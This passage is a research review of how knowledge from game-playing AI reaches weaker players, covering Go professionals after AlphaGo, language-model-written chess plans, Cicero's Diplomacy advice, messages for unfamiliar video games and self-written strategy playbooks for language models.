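Go offers much more data on what experts learn from a superhuman program. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a later program to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Move quality had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index before AlphaGo, and 0.09 points lower afterwards.

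Memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain the players' improvement. Moves that differed from the program's first choice, about 60% of all human moves, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before by move 21. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

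Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals between 2014 and 2020, and their results give some idea of what the players learned from. For the first year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, players could study its moves but had to guess the reasons, and their own moves improved only slightly. In October 2017, a free program called Leela Zero was released, which shows its candidate moves, the estimated winning chance for each, and the predicted continuation of the game. The players then improved much more, almost entirely in their first 50 moves.

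Korean men have to spend 18 to 24 months in the military, and some of the players had no access to these programs while serving. Those players did not improve significantly, but those with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so access may not explain the whole difference. *Computers and chess masters* reports that in a separate study of Go, the quality of individual decisions rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained much more than older ones.

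Shin, Kim and Kim describe Leela Zero's output as the program's reasoning process, but it consists of moves and numbers. Leela Zero may have helped players more than AlphaGo's published games did partly because they could analyse any position with it, including their own mistakes, as often as they liked. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed set of lines, and suggest that a future study let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds.

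The evidence from Go therefore favours many examples with immediate feedback over a few examples without it. It is weaker on the value of words, because the studies compare players with and without access to a program and can't separate the effect of what players saw on the screen from the effect of what they told each other. Professionals discussed AlphaGo's games with one another to work out the purpose of its moves, and they may have discussed Leela Zero's suggestions too.

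Top Go players have not yet deduced the general principles behind AI programs' moves, according to Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University quoted in the February 2026 article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. One player in the article describes learning from AI as developing an intuition more than reasoning through each move. If that is typical, professionals have improved without gaining much that they could write down for a weaker player.

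## Chess engine plans put into words

Go professionals have learned a great deal from AI programs but have put little of it into words. In a July 2026 study, Cui and colleagues instead start with written advice. A language model turns a chess engine's plan for one position into a short paragraph, a weaker player reads it while playing on from that position, and the engine evaluates the result.

### From a tree of moves to a paragraph

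The study uses chess puzzles of a fixed length, in which the solver makes the first and last moves. Stockfish builds a tree of continuations from the starting position. The tree includes only the engine's best move at each of the solver's turns and its three highest-ranked replies at each of the opponent's turns. The tree for a 3-ply puzzle has seven moves: the solver's first move, three replies and an answer to each. The tree for a 5-ply puzzle has 25 moves, and would have about 2,500 if it included all 35 or so legal replies at each of the opponent's turns.

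A language model then receives the position and the tree and is told to describe the plan briefly, in a way another player can follow. In one puzzle, a rook is giving check to Black's king. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, wrote an 80-word plan in which Black captures with the king. It gave the right answer to each of White's three replies and added that Black comes out well ahead. It also called the rook a knight, but a reader who plays the named move still captures the right piece.

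In other conditions, the writer works from keywords instead of the tree. The keywords are themes, such as "fork", that Lichess users have voted to attach to the puzzle. The writer may also revise its text up to three times after criticism from the same model.

### Playing on against several replies

A puzzle normally follows the main line, in which both sides play the engine's best moves. A text could do well on such a test by listing those moves and ignoring everything else. Cui and colleagues therefore make the reader face several replies:

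1. The reader makes a move.
2. The engine selects its three highest-ranked replies.
3. The reader answers each one, and the engine evaluates the three resulting positions.
4. Play continues from the position that is worst for the reader, until the puzzle ends.

The score is the reader's winning chance in the final position, from 0 to 1, according to the Lichess curve. A score of 0.877 in a single position would mean a lead of more than five pawns.

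This is an easy substitute for measuring exploitability, but it can miss weaknesses. A fourth reply might have done more damage, and the engine picks the strongest replies against perfect play, which may not be the ones that confuse this reader. The test also uses the same three replies as the tree, so a reader who follows the plan never faces a reply that the tree doesn't cover.

### Keywords, prose and move trees compared

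The readers in the main experiment were o3 and gpt-oss-120b, a weaker OpenAI model. The scores below are averages over five runs on 100 puzzles.

| Advice | gpt-oss-120b | Gap closed | o3 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195 | – | 0.622 | – |
| Keywords | 0.320 | 18% | 0.611 | −4% |
| o3's prose | 0.580 | 56% | 0.813 | 75% |
| Move tree | 0.602 | 60% | 0.851 | 90% |
| Engine's own play | 0.877 | 100% | 0.877 | 100% |

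The tree gave gpt-oss-120b the right answer to every reply in the test, but the model still closed only 60% of the gap. It lost only another 0.022 when prose replaced the tree, and that difference could be chance. So gpt-oss-120b lost far more skill in using the advice than o3 lost in writing it. When o3 was the reader, it lost 0.038 with prose instead of the tree.

Keywords leave out most of a plan. If there were 64 equally common themes, naming one would supply six bits, while the seven moves of a 3-ply plan take about 35. A player who hears "fork" still has to find the piece, the square and the follow-up. The hint helped the weaker model somewhat, perhaps by narrowing its search. The stronger model probably checks for forks anyway, and its small loss is within the variation between runs.

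Expanding the keywords into prose helped only if the model writing it knew enough chess. From the same keywords, o3 wrote texts that raised gpt-oss-120b's score to 0.475, partly because o3 added moves of its own. Texts by gpt-oss-120b lowered o3's score to 0.519, which widened the gap by 40%. In the rook puzzle, both writers, given only the keywords, recommended capturing with the queen, which was illegal because the king was in check and only the king could capture.

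Revision had similarly mixed effects. When o3 revised its own texts, it scored 0.851 as the reader, the same as with the tree, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.654, more than with the tree. But when gpt-oss-120b revised its own texts, o3's score as the reader fell from 0.795 to 0.678. In its first text about the rook puzzle, gpt-oss-120b correctly wrote that Black comes out ahead, but after three rounds of criticism it advised Black to accept that the game was essentially lost.

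### How the text grows

When the plan for the rook puzzle covers one reply, the tree has 3 moves and o3's text has 42 words. With three replies, the tree has 7 moves and the text 80 words, and with five, 11 moves and 102 words. From one reply to five, the number of moves nearly quadruples, while the text becomes about two and a half times as long. The difference is greater in longer puzzles, because each new reply leads to further replies. Cui and colleagues store the tree as JSON, a structured data format, and with six replies per turn some of these files no longer fit into o3's input.

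The prose grows more slowly than the tree partly because the writer cuts narration when there is more to cover. In longer puzzles, the writer also leaves out whole branches. Readers still scored about as well with the prose as with the tree.

The comparison slightly favors prose, because JSON is a bulky way to write down moves. A chess player could write the seven moves of the rook puzzle on one line, in far fewer than 80 words. The rest of the paragraph is reasons and encouragement, and the study did not test a plain list of moves, which would show what these add.

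### Texts by people and by a machine

Thirty university students also took the test, using 30 puzzles from Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student solved ten puzzles without advice, ten with the book's solution and ten with a text by o3. The researchers rotated the puzzles among these conditions and spread players of different strengths evenly.

| Advice | Three replies | Gap closed | Main line only | Gap closed |
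|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | – | 0.452 | – |
| Book's solution | 0.531 | 33% | 0.573 | 45% |
| o3's text | 0.513 | 27% | 0.604 | 56% |
| Optimum | 0.722 | 100% | 0.722 | 100% |

The book's solutions did better than o3's texts against three replies but worse on the main line. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3's texts convey the main line well but explain the alternatives less effectively than the book.

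One puzzle shows how this might happen. The book explains in 19 words that White sacrifices the queen and regains it with a knight fork, winning a piece. The machine's 70-word text also covers two replies that the book doesn't mention, and it wrongly calls a black knight a pawn. If Black follows the main line, a student only has to copy the moves. If Black replies differently, the student has to find the right clause in the longer text or work out a move from the idea in the shorter one, and the idea may be easier to use.

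The reversal may also be due to chance. If the reported spread of about 0.125 is the variation among the 30 students, each average has a standard error of about 0.023, and the two kinds of text differ by only 0.018 and 0.031. The book's lead is narrow, but if that puzzle is typical, its text helped students at least as much against varied replies with about a quarter as many words.

o3 read the same texts and did better with the machine's in both tests, reaching the optimum on the main line. Testing advice only on language models would therefore have favoured the longer texts. Both o3 and the students took a slightly easier version of the test here. Play stopped as soon as the reader left the engine's plan in the worst branch, so later mistakes didn't count.

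### Chinese chess and stronger readers

Cui and colleagues repeated the machine experiment on 50 positions from Chinese chess, a game with much less English-language material for a model to learn from. Without advice, o3 scored 0.083, against an optimum of 0.651. The prose raised its score to 0.388, closing 54% of the gap, and the tree raised it to 0.453, closing 65%.

In ordinary chess, the tree had closed 90% of the gap for the same reader. Both trees list the moves, so a reader who only looked them up should have done about equally well in the two games. The researchers infer that o3 treats the tree as a hint and relies on its own understanding of the game to choose a move. The usefulness of advice may therefore depend on what the reader already knows, even when the advice looks like a complete set of instructions.

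Newer language models would need less help with these puzzles. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates a Lichess rating of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on 32 games each. The paper's own model, QUEEN, combines a small language model with a chess network and writes an explanation with each move. It reaches 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730.

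QUEEN still plays worse than the chess network it contains. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in language. Despite its playing strength, QUEEN's explanations scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's for their use of chess ideas (2.76 versus 3.61 out of 5), though GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the judge.

### An answer or a skill

The main objection to these results is that the paragraphs name the moves. A reader can do much better on a puzzle by copying them and be no better at the next one. Cui and colleagues didn't compare their readers' unaided play before and after reading advice, so their experiments can't show whether the readers learned anything.

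A later study, Press and Golubev's *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), looked for reusable ideas in such texts. They had Anthropic's Fable 5 write plans for 100 positions from master games, using Cui and colleagues' prompt. They then turned the claims in each plan into yes-or-no tests of a position and applied these to 24 positions that arise a few moves later. Eight followed the best move and kept its advantage, eight followed a weaker move, and eight followed the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. A claim's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

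The last group helps identify superficial claims. "Black has a pawn on d6" may be true after the best move and false after the weaker one, but the claim scores zero if the pawn is still there after the later mistake. The plans averaged 2.4%, and asking the model directly for general ideas gave 3.1%. The best method scored 29.6%, using motifs that the model proposed and a program checked against 200,000 positions. One such motif is being ahead in material, which holds in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones.

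A plan is meant to guide moves, so it was bound to do badly as a test of positions. The low score still suggests that the texts contain little a reader could apply even a few moves later. But Press and Golubev didn't test whether reading motifs makes anyone play better, and their method is closer to searching for concepts in AlphaZero than to writing a plan for the next few moves.

An older experiment, *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020), did test players without help. Its 60 online participants played nine short chess endgames a day for three days, with advice available only in the middle three games each day. Some players never received advice, one group saw the best move highlighted, and two other groups saw the move and read reasons for it. In the unaided games, players who had seen only the move did not do significantly better than those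 who had never received advice. Players who had read the fullest reasons, which mentioned captures, checks and checkmates as well as the engine's own criteria, did do significantly better.

The fullest reasons also led to more wins than the highlighted move alone, but not to significantly better moves on average. With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the move. It gives some evidence that reasons can teach players something beyond what they learn from the move alone.

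A much larger experiment suggests that it also matters when the player sees the answer. Stefanos Poulidis worked on it with Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who had also run the kitchen experiment. In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, more than 200 chess-club students trained for 12 weeks. Every student got an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, but the alert didn't give the move. After the student had moved, the program showed any missed solution and explained it. Only one of the two groups also had a button that revealed the best move and the idea behind it before they moved.

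Students without a button for requesting AI help improved by 64%, and those with it improved by 30%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students with the button played better during training but worse in tests without help. Their requests rose from about five per game to 11. The harm to learning came from requests in positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, which may explain part of the difference in improvement. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference remained weeks later.

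Both groups saw solutions with explanations, so naming the move does not by itself prevent learning. The students learned more when they had to look for the move first. Paragraphs like o3's reveal the move before the reader has tried to find it. Hiding the move until afterwards might teach more but lower the reader's score on that puzzle.

### Advice during a game of Diplomacy

In a live game, a player may want good moves more than lasting skill. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) tested advice that suggests moves in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The aim is to control more than half of the map's supply centres. The advice came from Cicero, a program that both plays and negotiates. Cicero worked out what it would do in the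 player's place and suggested the resulting orders and messages, updating its suggestions whenever the player sent a message.

Forty-one people took part in 12 games. Every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player suggested orders, suggested messages, both or neither. First-time players accepted 32.6% of the suggested orders, while experienced players accepted 6.4%. Both groups accepted few of the messages.

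Players gained the most supply centres on turns when they received both suggested orders and suggested messages. In the statistical model, novices who had both did about as well as experienced players. The five games where novices received both had one early elimination in total, compared with the usual three or four per game. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Suggested messages without orders were slightly harmful.

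Both the effects and the sample are small. Having no advice lowered the predicted result of a turn by about 0.05 supply centres, or one centre in 20 turns. Advice from one turn may also have helped on the next, which would hide part of the benefit. Because players accepted so little of the advice, Gu and colleagues argue that players can gain from advice they don't follow, and novices did often adapt a suggestion instead of copying it. But Cicero wrote new advice for every turn, so the results don't show how much a novice could gain from one reusable page.

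Some of the advice also suited Cicero's plans better than the player's. A player who wanted an alliance with a neighbour might receive orders to attack it. Such orders could be strong for a program that could handle the consequences but poor for a person with other plans.

### Moves a weaker player can follow up

Chess players have the same trouble with engine moves, which often work only if the next several moves are right too. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), engines frequently recommend sequences that most players can't follow. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this hurts play by pairing strong engines with a weak partner.

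In their tag-team version of chess, each side pairs a strong engine with Maia, a program that imitates players rated about 1100 on Lichess. Before every move, a coin toss decides which partner makes it, and the two can't consult. One team's engine was Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The other's averaged the results of each possible move over the four combinations of players who might make the next two plies, then chose the move with the best average.

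This engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but when each played with a weak partner, its team scored 66.5% against Leela's. The engine's own moves lost slightly more winning chance than Leela's, 1.37 percentage points per move compared with 1.16. But its partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21 because Leela's best moves left that partner in positions it couldn't handle.

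Part of the advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team rather than from better teamwork. In another version, the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses the move. An engine whose search accounted for how Maia tends to play scored about 60% in this version, although it lost almost every ordinary game against Leela. Maia scored only 40% when it took the strong engine's place, so being weak is not enough to do well in this role.

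The adjustment has to fit the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with imitations of 23 individual players, the tag-team engine still used a general model of players at that level, and its median score fell to 53.3%. Engines adapted to Maia gained nothing when paired with a weakened Stockfish, which was as strong as Maia but played very differently. These partners were all programs, so the effects may differ in size for people, and nobody gave the partners written advice.

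These results suggest that the engine's best move may be the wrong one to recommend in a written plan. A coach might prefer a slightly worse move that leads to a position the student knows how to play. Cui and colleagues' test would penalise that choice, because it stops at the end of the puzzle and scores the final position with the Lichess curve for players rated 2300. A student rated 800 who reaches a position worth 0.877 still has to win it without help from the written plan.

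## Messages between players of unfamiliar video games

In *Language and Experience*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Cédric Colas and colleagues studied advice for games whose rules the reader has to discover, whereas a reader of chess advice already knows the rules. People played small video games and wrote messages for the next player. The researchers also built a program that can learn from such messages and write its own.

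### Ten games of coloured squares

In all ten games, the player moves a dark blue square around a grid of other coloured squares without being told what the colours do. In *preconditions*, the player has to reach gold squares that lie behind green ones. The green squares kill any player who hasn't first collected a white square. In *avoidGeorge*, an enemy turns green squares purple, and the player has to turn them back so that at least one is green when time runs out. Each game has four levels, and players had 15 lives to finish them.

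Each of the 120 participants played five of the games. Forty played without advice. Another 40 read a message from one of those players, and the last 40 read a message from the program. Readers could look at the message throughout the game. Writers had to spend at least 30 seconds on each message and received the same bonus as their reader, up to 20 cents per game, so they had a reason to be helpful.

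The ten human messages printed in the paper run from 26 to 146 words, with a median of about 47, and the program's ten examples run from 55 to 98. At one bit per character, 47 words carry about 260 bits. For a game with five kinds of object, the paper gives the number of possible rule sets as 10²⁰ in one place and 10³⁰ in another. Specifying one takes 66 to 100 bits if all are equally likely, so a typical message has room for the complete rules.

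### What readers gained

Human messages reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. If these are attempts per level, with one as the minimum, the messages closed 58% of the gap to that minimum for people and 83% for the program. Colas and colleagues also scored each player from 0 to 1 according to how many levels they solved and how quickly. People gained 0.12 and the program only 0.04, probably because the program already learned fast without help.

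The benefit depended on whether a player mainly lacked knowledge or quick fingers.

| Game | What the player needs | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|
| *relational* | Knowing which objects combine into new ones | Large for people, but the program had trouble with imprecise human messages |
| *avoidGeorge* | Knowing how to restore green squares | Clear for people and the program |
| *beesAndBirds*, *jaws*, *pushBoulders* | Knowing which colours are deadly | Clear for people and the program |
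| *aliens*, *missileCommand*, *plaqueAttack* | Fast, accurate shooting | Small for people |

The paper contradicts itself about *portals*, a game with teleporters and several dangers. It lists the game among those in which advice helped most and later among those in which people hardly improved.

In the game *relational*, a quarter of the players without advice tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the program, while 40% solved fewer than two levels. Players who read how to make the necessary objects found the combinations 43 to 83% faster. In four of the games, people and programs that had received warnings died 37 to 67% less often.

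Longer messages helped more, as did those that explained in detail how to win. In Levari and colleagues' word game, by contrast, the best players' longer lists of tips helped no more than other people's. A player who isn't told a fact about an unfamiliar game can lose several lives rediscovering it, so an additional sentence may help more there than in a game whose rules everyone knows.

### A message as evidence

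The program considers 20 theories of the game at once. Each theory is itself a small program that specifies how every colour moves, what happens when two colours touch, and how the player wins or loses. The computer can run a theory to check whether it predicts what has happened so far. It then combines this experience *E* with the message *L* to judge each theory *T*:

P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*).

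P(*T*) is the theory's initial probability, which is higher for simpler rules. P(*E* | *T*) measures how well the theory predicts the player's experience. P(*L* | *T*) is the probability that a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, would write exactly this message to a future player if given a description of the theory.

Suppose the message is "Avoid yellow" and the reader is considering three theories, with invented numbers:

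| Theory | Belief before | Chance of this message | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow kills you | 20% | 1% | 0.00200 | 76% |
| Yellow does nothing | 60% | 0.1% | 0.00060 | 23% |
| Touching yellow wins | 20% | 0.01% | 0.00002 | 1% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three. Someone who believes that yellow kills is ten times as likely to write the message as someone who believes that yellow does nothing, so the message provides log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of evidence for the first theory over the second. The result depends only on these ratios, so the method works even though any exact wording is very improbable.

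Twenty theories are a tiny sample of 10²⁰, so the right one will rarely be among them at the start. The program therefore repeatedly changes single rules and tends to keep the changes that fit the evidence better. The language model also answers multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens when the player touches yellow, and its answers make some changes more likely than others. When Colas and colleagues removed these suggestions, the program lost about two thirds of its gain from advice.

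The program chooses its moves by simulating the most probable theory ten steps ahead. It looks for ways to win, and also for contacts for which its theories predict different results, because it will learn the most from those contacts.

People did about equally well with human messages and with the program's. The program learned more from messages it had written than from human ones, even when it had written them after watching recordings of human players. The researchers attribute this difference to style. One person wrote that "orange is like terminator", which another person understands at once. But the program also has an unfair advantage with its own messages, since the writer and the reader use the same language model with the same instructions. This is close to the prior agreement that theorists of teaching exclude as collusion. The instructions ask the writer to list every deadly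 contact, so if a message leaves a colour out, the program has some reason to treat that colour as safe, whereas people often forget to mention things.

### A false warning

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. One printed example, for *avoidGeorge*, recommends turning green squares purple, which is the opposite of what the player needs to do. Another reported error in this game was a false warning that the green squares were dangerous. In their first three attempts, the person and the program that received this warning never touched the squares, while other players touched them five times on average.

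A false warning can last a long time because a reader who obeys it never sees the evidence against it. In the example with the yellow squares, a single harmless touch would rule out both "yellow kills you" and "touching yellow wins", but a reader who is 76% sure that yellow kills has little reason to try. A reader who follows false advice to touch a deadly square loses a life and immediately learns that the advice was wrong. Colas and colleagues don't report whether the false warning worsened the two readers' final results. This single case shows how bad advice can restrict exploration, but not how much that hurts performance.

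The program gave messages especially heavy weight. According to the conference slides for *Language and Experience*, it assumes that the writer knows the true rules. If it instead allowed an 11% chance that the writer was wrong about yellow, mistaking a harmless square for a deadly one or the reverse, "Avoid yellow" would raise its estimated probability that yellow kills to 56% instead of 76%, and it might test the square sooner. The human readers had been told that messages might contain mistakes, but the one who received the false warning still followed it.

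### The same messages for a plain language model

Colas and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-70B play the games directly. It could reason before each move and keep up to 400 words of notes. Without advice, it solved no levels in seven of the ten games and never more than one in the others. With advice, it did not learn significantly better and solved the first level in only three games.

The plain model could probably understand the messages, since the successful program used this same language model to interpret them. Its written reasoning showed that it had trouble working out the rules, making plans and carrying them out. A message can help it work out the rules, but the model still has to make the plans and carry them out. The comparison also favours the program, which had a simulator and a list of the kinds of rule that could occur.

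Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and newer models play such games much better. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that reason at length before acting and can look back over the whole game. The best model solved 65% of the levels, while people solved 75%, and most models took about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. Botos and colleagues note that the earlier test used an older kind of model and a separate prompt for every move. Their main experiment didn't include messages from other players, so it doesn't show how much such messages would help the newer models.

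### Messages passed down a chain

A message can also pass through a chain of players. In *Growing knowledge culturally across generations to solve novel, complex tasks*, Tessler, Tsividis and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten games of the same kind with only two lives per game, then passed a message to the next person. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could edit, extend or delete.

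The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation won about 1.5 more than the one before, reaching roughly 30 by the eighth. Each game had four to six levels, for a total of 40 to 60, so the gain of about 10 levels equals a quarter to a half of the levels the first players didn't win. Later players also needed fewer key presses to win a level.

The messages accumulated knowledge. Their median length grew from two sentences to six, and about 80% of the edits, measured in characters, were additions. But in most games, the average chain of eight people, with two lives each, reached the same highest level as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about the same number of lives to get there.

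The editable text probably helped, because a player who learned nothing could pass on the old message unchanged. Chains in which one person failed the first level often recovered in the next generation. Tessler and colleagues caution that knowledge might not accumulate if every player had to start with a blank page.

In a similar experiment by Colas and colleagues, programs formed chains of ten, and each wrote a new message from its own best theory. Scores levelled off quickly. On the scale from 0 to 1, every later generation scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first, so the first message produced at least three quarters of the gain. In *relational* and *plaqueAttack*, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones.

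### Rules of the world and judgement

Most of the useful sentences in these messages are facts about how a game works. A player who doesn't know that orange squares are deadly may lose several lives finding out, and a few words prevent that. A chess player already knows what every piece can do, so a strong player can instead offer judgement about which legal move is best. The reader can't check that judgement in one try, as they could by touching an orange square.

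The chess equivalent of these messages would be the rules of the game. They would greatly help someone who had never seen chess, but not a club player, who already knows them. The large gains in unfamiliar video games are therefore poor evidence of how much a page of chess advice can help.

Some messages contain strategic judgement. One player of *missileCommand* explained that it can be worth losing a green square to a fast yellow attacker if this leaves time to destroy two or three slower red ones. Players in the chains warned each other not to push boxes against a wall, where they get stuck. Colas and colleagues' program can use such advice only as a clue to the rules, so its gains come from learning the rules faster. People may have benefited from both faster rule learning and the strategic advice itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

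Knowing a game's rules is enough only for a player who can work out how to use them. *Witness* (2026) tested this by giving language models either a card with the true rules of a game whose rules were hidden, or a text of the same length with general hints. Compared with the hints, the card raised Opus-5's score by 34.1 points to 97.8, and the model solved every level. Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker player, gained 1 point and reached 10.1. If the maximum score is 100, the card closed 94% of the gap to a perfect score for Opus-5 and 1% for Qwen3.8-27B.

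A judgement can sometimes be stated as briefly as a fact. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had people collect points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Of 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered it. In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had found the strategy by trial and error. Nine of these groups still used it four generations later.

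"Accept early losses" is short enough to fit into any of the video-game messages, and 30 to 50% of the people in the groups that began with machines described the strategy in writing when asked. But the next generation never saw these descriptions. They watched another player's moves, copied them and then tried the same network themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sentence alone would have been enough to teach the strategy.

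## Playbooks for language models that play games

A language model can write advice for itself. It plays some games, reads the records and results, and writes a page or more of strategy, called a playbook. It then plays again with the playbook at the start of its prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so any improvement has to come from the text. A stronger model can also write the playbook for a weaker one.

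### A playbook written after ten games

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) presents 22 social games for language models and uses three of them, all with hidden roles, to test a playbook method called SPARTAN. In Werewolves, two players secretly belong to a team that kills someone every night, and everyone votes each day on whom to eliminate. In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows a secret location. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions, which hidden spies try to sabotage.

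The model plays ten games against copies of itself. It then reads the complete records, including the secret moves, and writes its playbook. Its instructions are to describe skills that would help in many social games and not to refer to particular games, because the later reader won't have the records. The playbooks run from 1,062 to 1,511 words, or two to three pages. At one bit per character, that is about 5,800 to 8,300 bits.

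The Werewolves playbook by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, advises players to establish a consistent character before lying, because small details are easier to keep up than an elaborate story. Players who pretend to have a special role should make a narrow claim, such as having inspected one person on the first night. Those who plan to stay quiet should give a reason early. Most of this advice would apply to any game of deception.

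He and colleagues gave the playbook to every player on one side, while the same model played the other side without it. They tested each side on 60 starting deals per game and compared the results with games from the same deals in which nobody had a playbook. They used the standard Elo formula to convert each change in win rate into points.

GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of their games without the playbook and 67% with it, a gain of about 215 Elo points. The playbook closes 48% of the gap to perfect play, even if a perfect team would win every game.

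The other results were much weaker. The table gives the change in Elo averaged over the three games. For example, the villagers are a majority side and the werewolves are a minority side.

| Text in the prompt | GPT-5-mini, majority | GPT-5-mini, minority | GPT-5-mini, average | Qwen3-32B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN playbook from the same game | +26 | +76 | +51 | +22 |
| SPARTAN playbook from all the games together | −97 | +47 | −25 | −21 |
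| SPARTAN playbook from the other games only | −64 | +39 | −13 | −45 |
| Short lessons from recent losses | +10 | +28 | +19 | +9 |
| Playbook written from the rules alone | −55 | −259 | −157 | +16 |
| Generic game advice | −41 | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Everyday social advice | +7 | +6 | +7 | −17 |

Only three of the 14 averages in the last two columns (+51, −157 and −45) differ clearly from zero. The gain of 51 points comes almost entirely from Werewolves, where GPT-5-mini gained about 140 points by the published win rates, averaged over both sides, compared with 20 in Resistance and −4 in Spyfall.

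GPT-5-mini wrote the generic advice from nearly the same instructions as the real playbooks, but without seeing any records or rules. The advice was 1,437 words, about the length of a real playbook. This control tests whether any sensible advice about social games would help, and on average the generic advice did not.

Playbooks from other games didn't help on average either. With both models, they tended to help the minority side and hurt the majority side. This may be because advice about hiding intentions helps a werewolf but makes a villager look suspicious, though the study didn't test this.

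He and colleagues call their findings mixed because the gains depend on the model, the game and the role. The gains also did not grow when GPT-5-mini played ten more games with its playbook and revised it. Over three such revisions, its average gain was 16, 0 and 19 points, and the werewolves' win rate fell from 67% to between 47% and 55%. The first Werewolves playbook may therefore have been unusually good by chance. The study's margins of error account for luck in the deals, but not for the chance that another ten games would have produced a worse playbook. The opponent was also always GPT-5-mini, so the playbook may work only against the way that model plays.

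### The playbook that made both sides lose more often

One playbook lowered the win rate of both sides in Werewolves, from 37% to 18% for the werewolves and from 63% to 40% for the villagers. Both could do worse because each side played against opponents without a playbook. GPT-5-mini wrote this playbook from the rules, without playing a game, using a method called Self-Refine in which it drafted a text, then criticised and revised it twice.

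The playbook recommends "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote against someone to see who defends them. Villagers who followed this advice cast 48% of their votes against a werewolf, compared with 68% without the playbook. Werewolves who followed it gave themselves away by calling for probe votes on the first day, which they did in 95% of games. The villagers then cast 82% of their votes against them.

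In Resistance, the model's rules-only playbook tells spies to sabotage every mission that both of them are on, which makes them expose each other. With the playbook, the spies sabotaged 38 missions together, compared with 15 without it, and won one game out of 60. One bad instruction in a 1,334-word playbook was enough to ruin their play. Qwen3-32B's rules-only playbooks don't contain this instruction and did no clear harm.

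Both ideas sound clever, and two rounds of self-criticism didn't remove them. Chess plans by gpt-oss-120b also got worse when the model criticised its own text. Playing a few games might have exposed the problem.

### Lessons from 2,000 games

Ten games are still a small sample for finding out which advice works. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, use 2,000 for each game they study. Their program starts with eight candidate texts. In each of five rounds, every candidate plays 50 games against the same model with an ordinary prompt. The program then ranks the candidates by

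score = *μ* − *σ*,

where *μ* is the estimated skill and *σ* the uncertainty of the estimate. A text that has won three games out of three therefore doesn't automatically beat one with a long record of success.

The program replaces the weakest texts with new ones. Some are random variations in playing style, and others draw on a store of lessons that the model has extracted from its games. The model merges similar lessons and deletes any two that contradict each other. Some games also restart from rarely seen positions so that the model can learn from them.

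Xie and colleagues tested the finished texts against three other language models. The table shows win rates for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The middle column shows its results with tree-of-thought, a standard instruction to consider several lines of reasoning before acting.

| Game | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to reason | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Negotiation | 31.3% | 26.3% | 54.9% |
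| Two Dollar (negotiation) | 32.2% | 27.0% | 52.4% |
| Kuhn Poker | 39.1% | 51.7% | 55.6% |
| Briscola (a card game) | 0.3% | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Simple Tak (a board game) | 21.4% | 23.8% | 41.8% |
| Average | 25.1% | 34.8% | 49.5% |

A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 20.9% to 44.3% with MEMO. These gains are much broader than SPARTAN's and hold against opponents that weren't involved in writing the advice.

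However, the instruction to reason, which contains no knowledge of the games, provides 40% of MEMO's average gain. In Briscola it did slightly better than MEMO, so a lack of Briscola strategy can't explain the model's near-total failure with the ordinary prompt. In the negotiation games, the instruction to reason made results worse, while MEMO's lessons included that the two players value resources differently, which the rules of Simple Negotiation don't mention.

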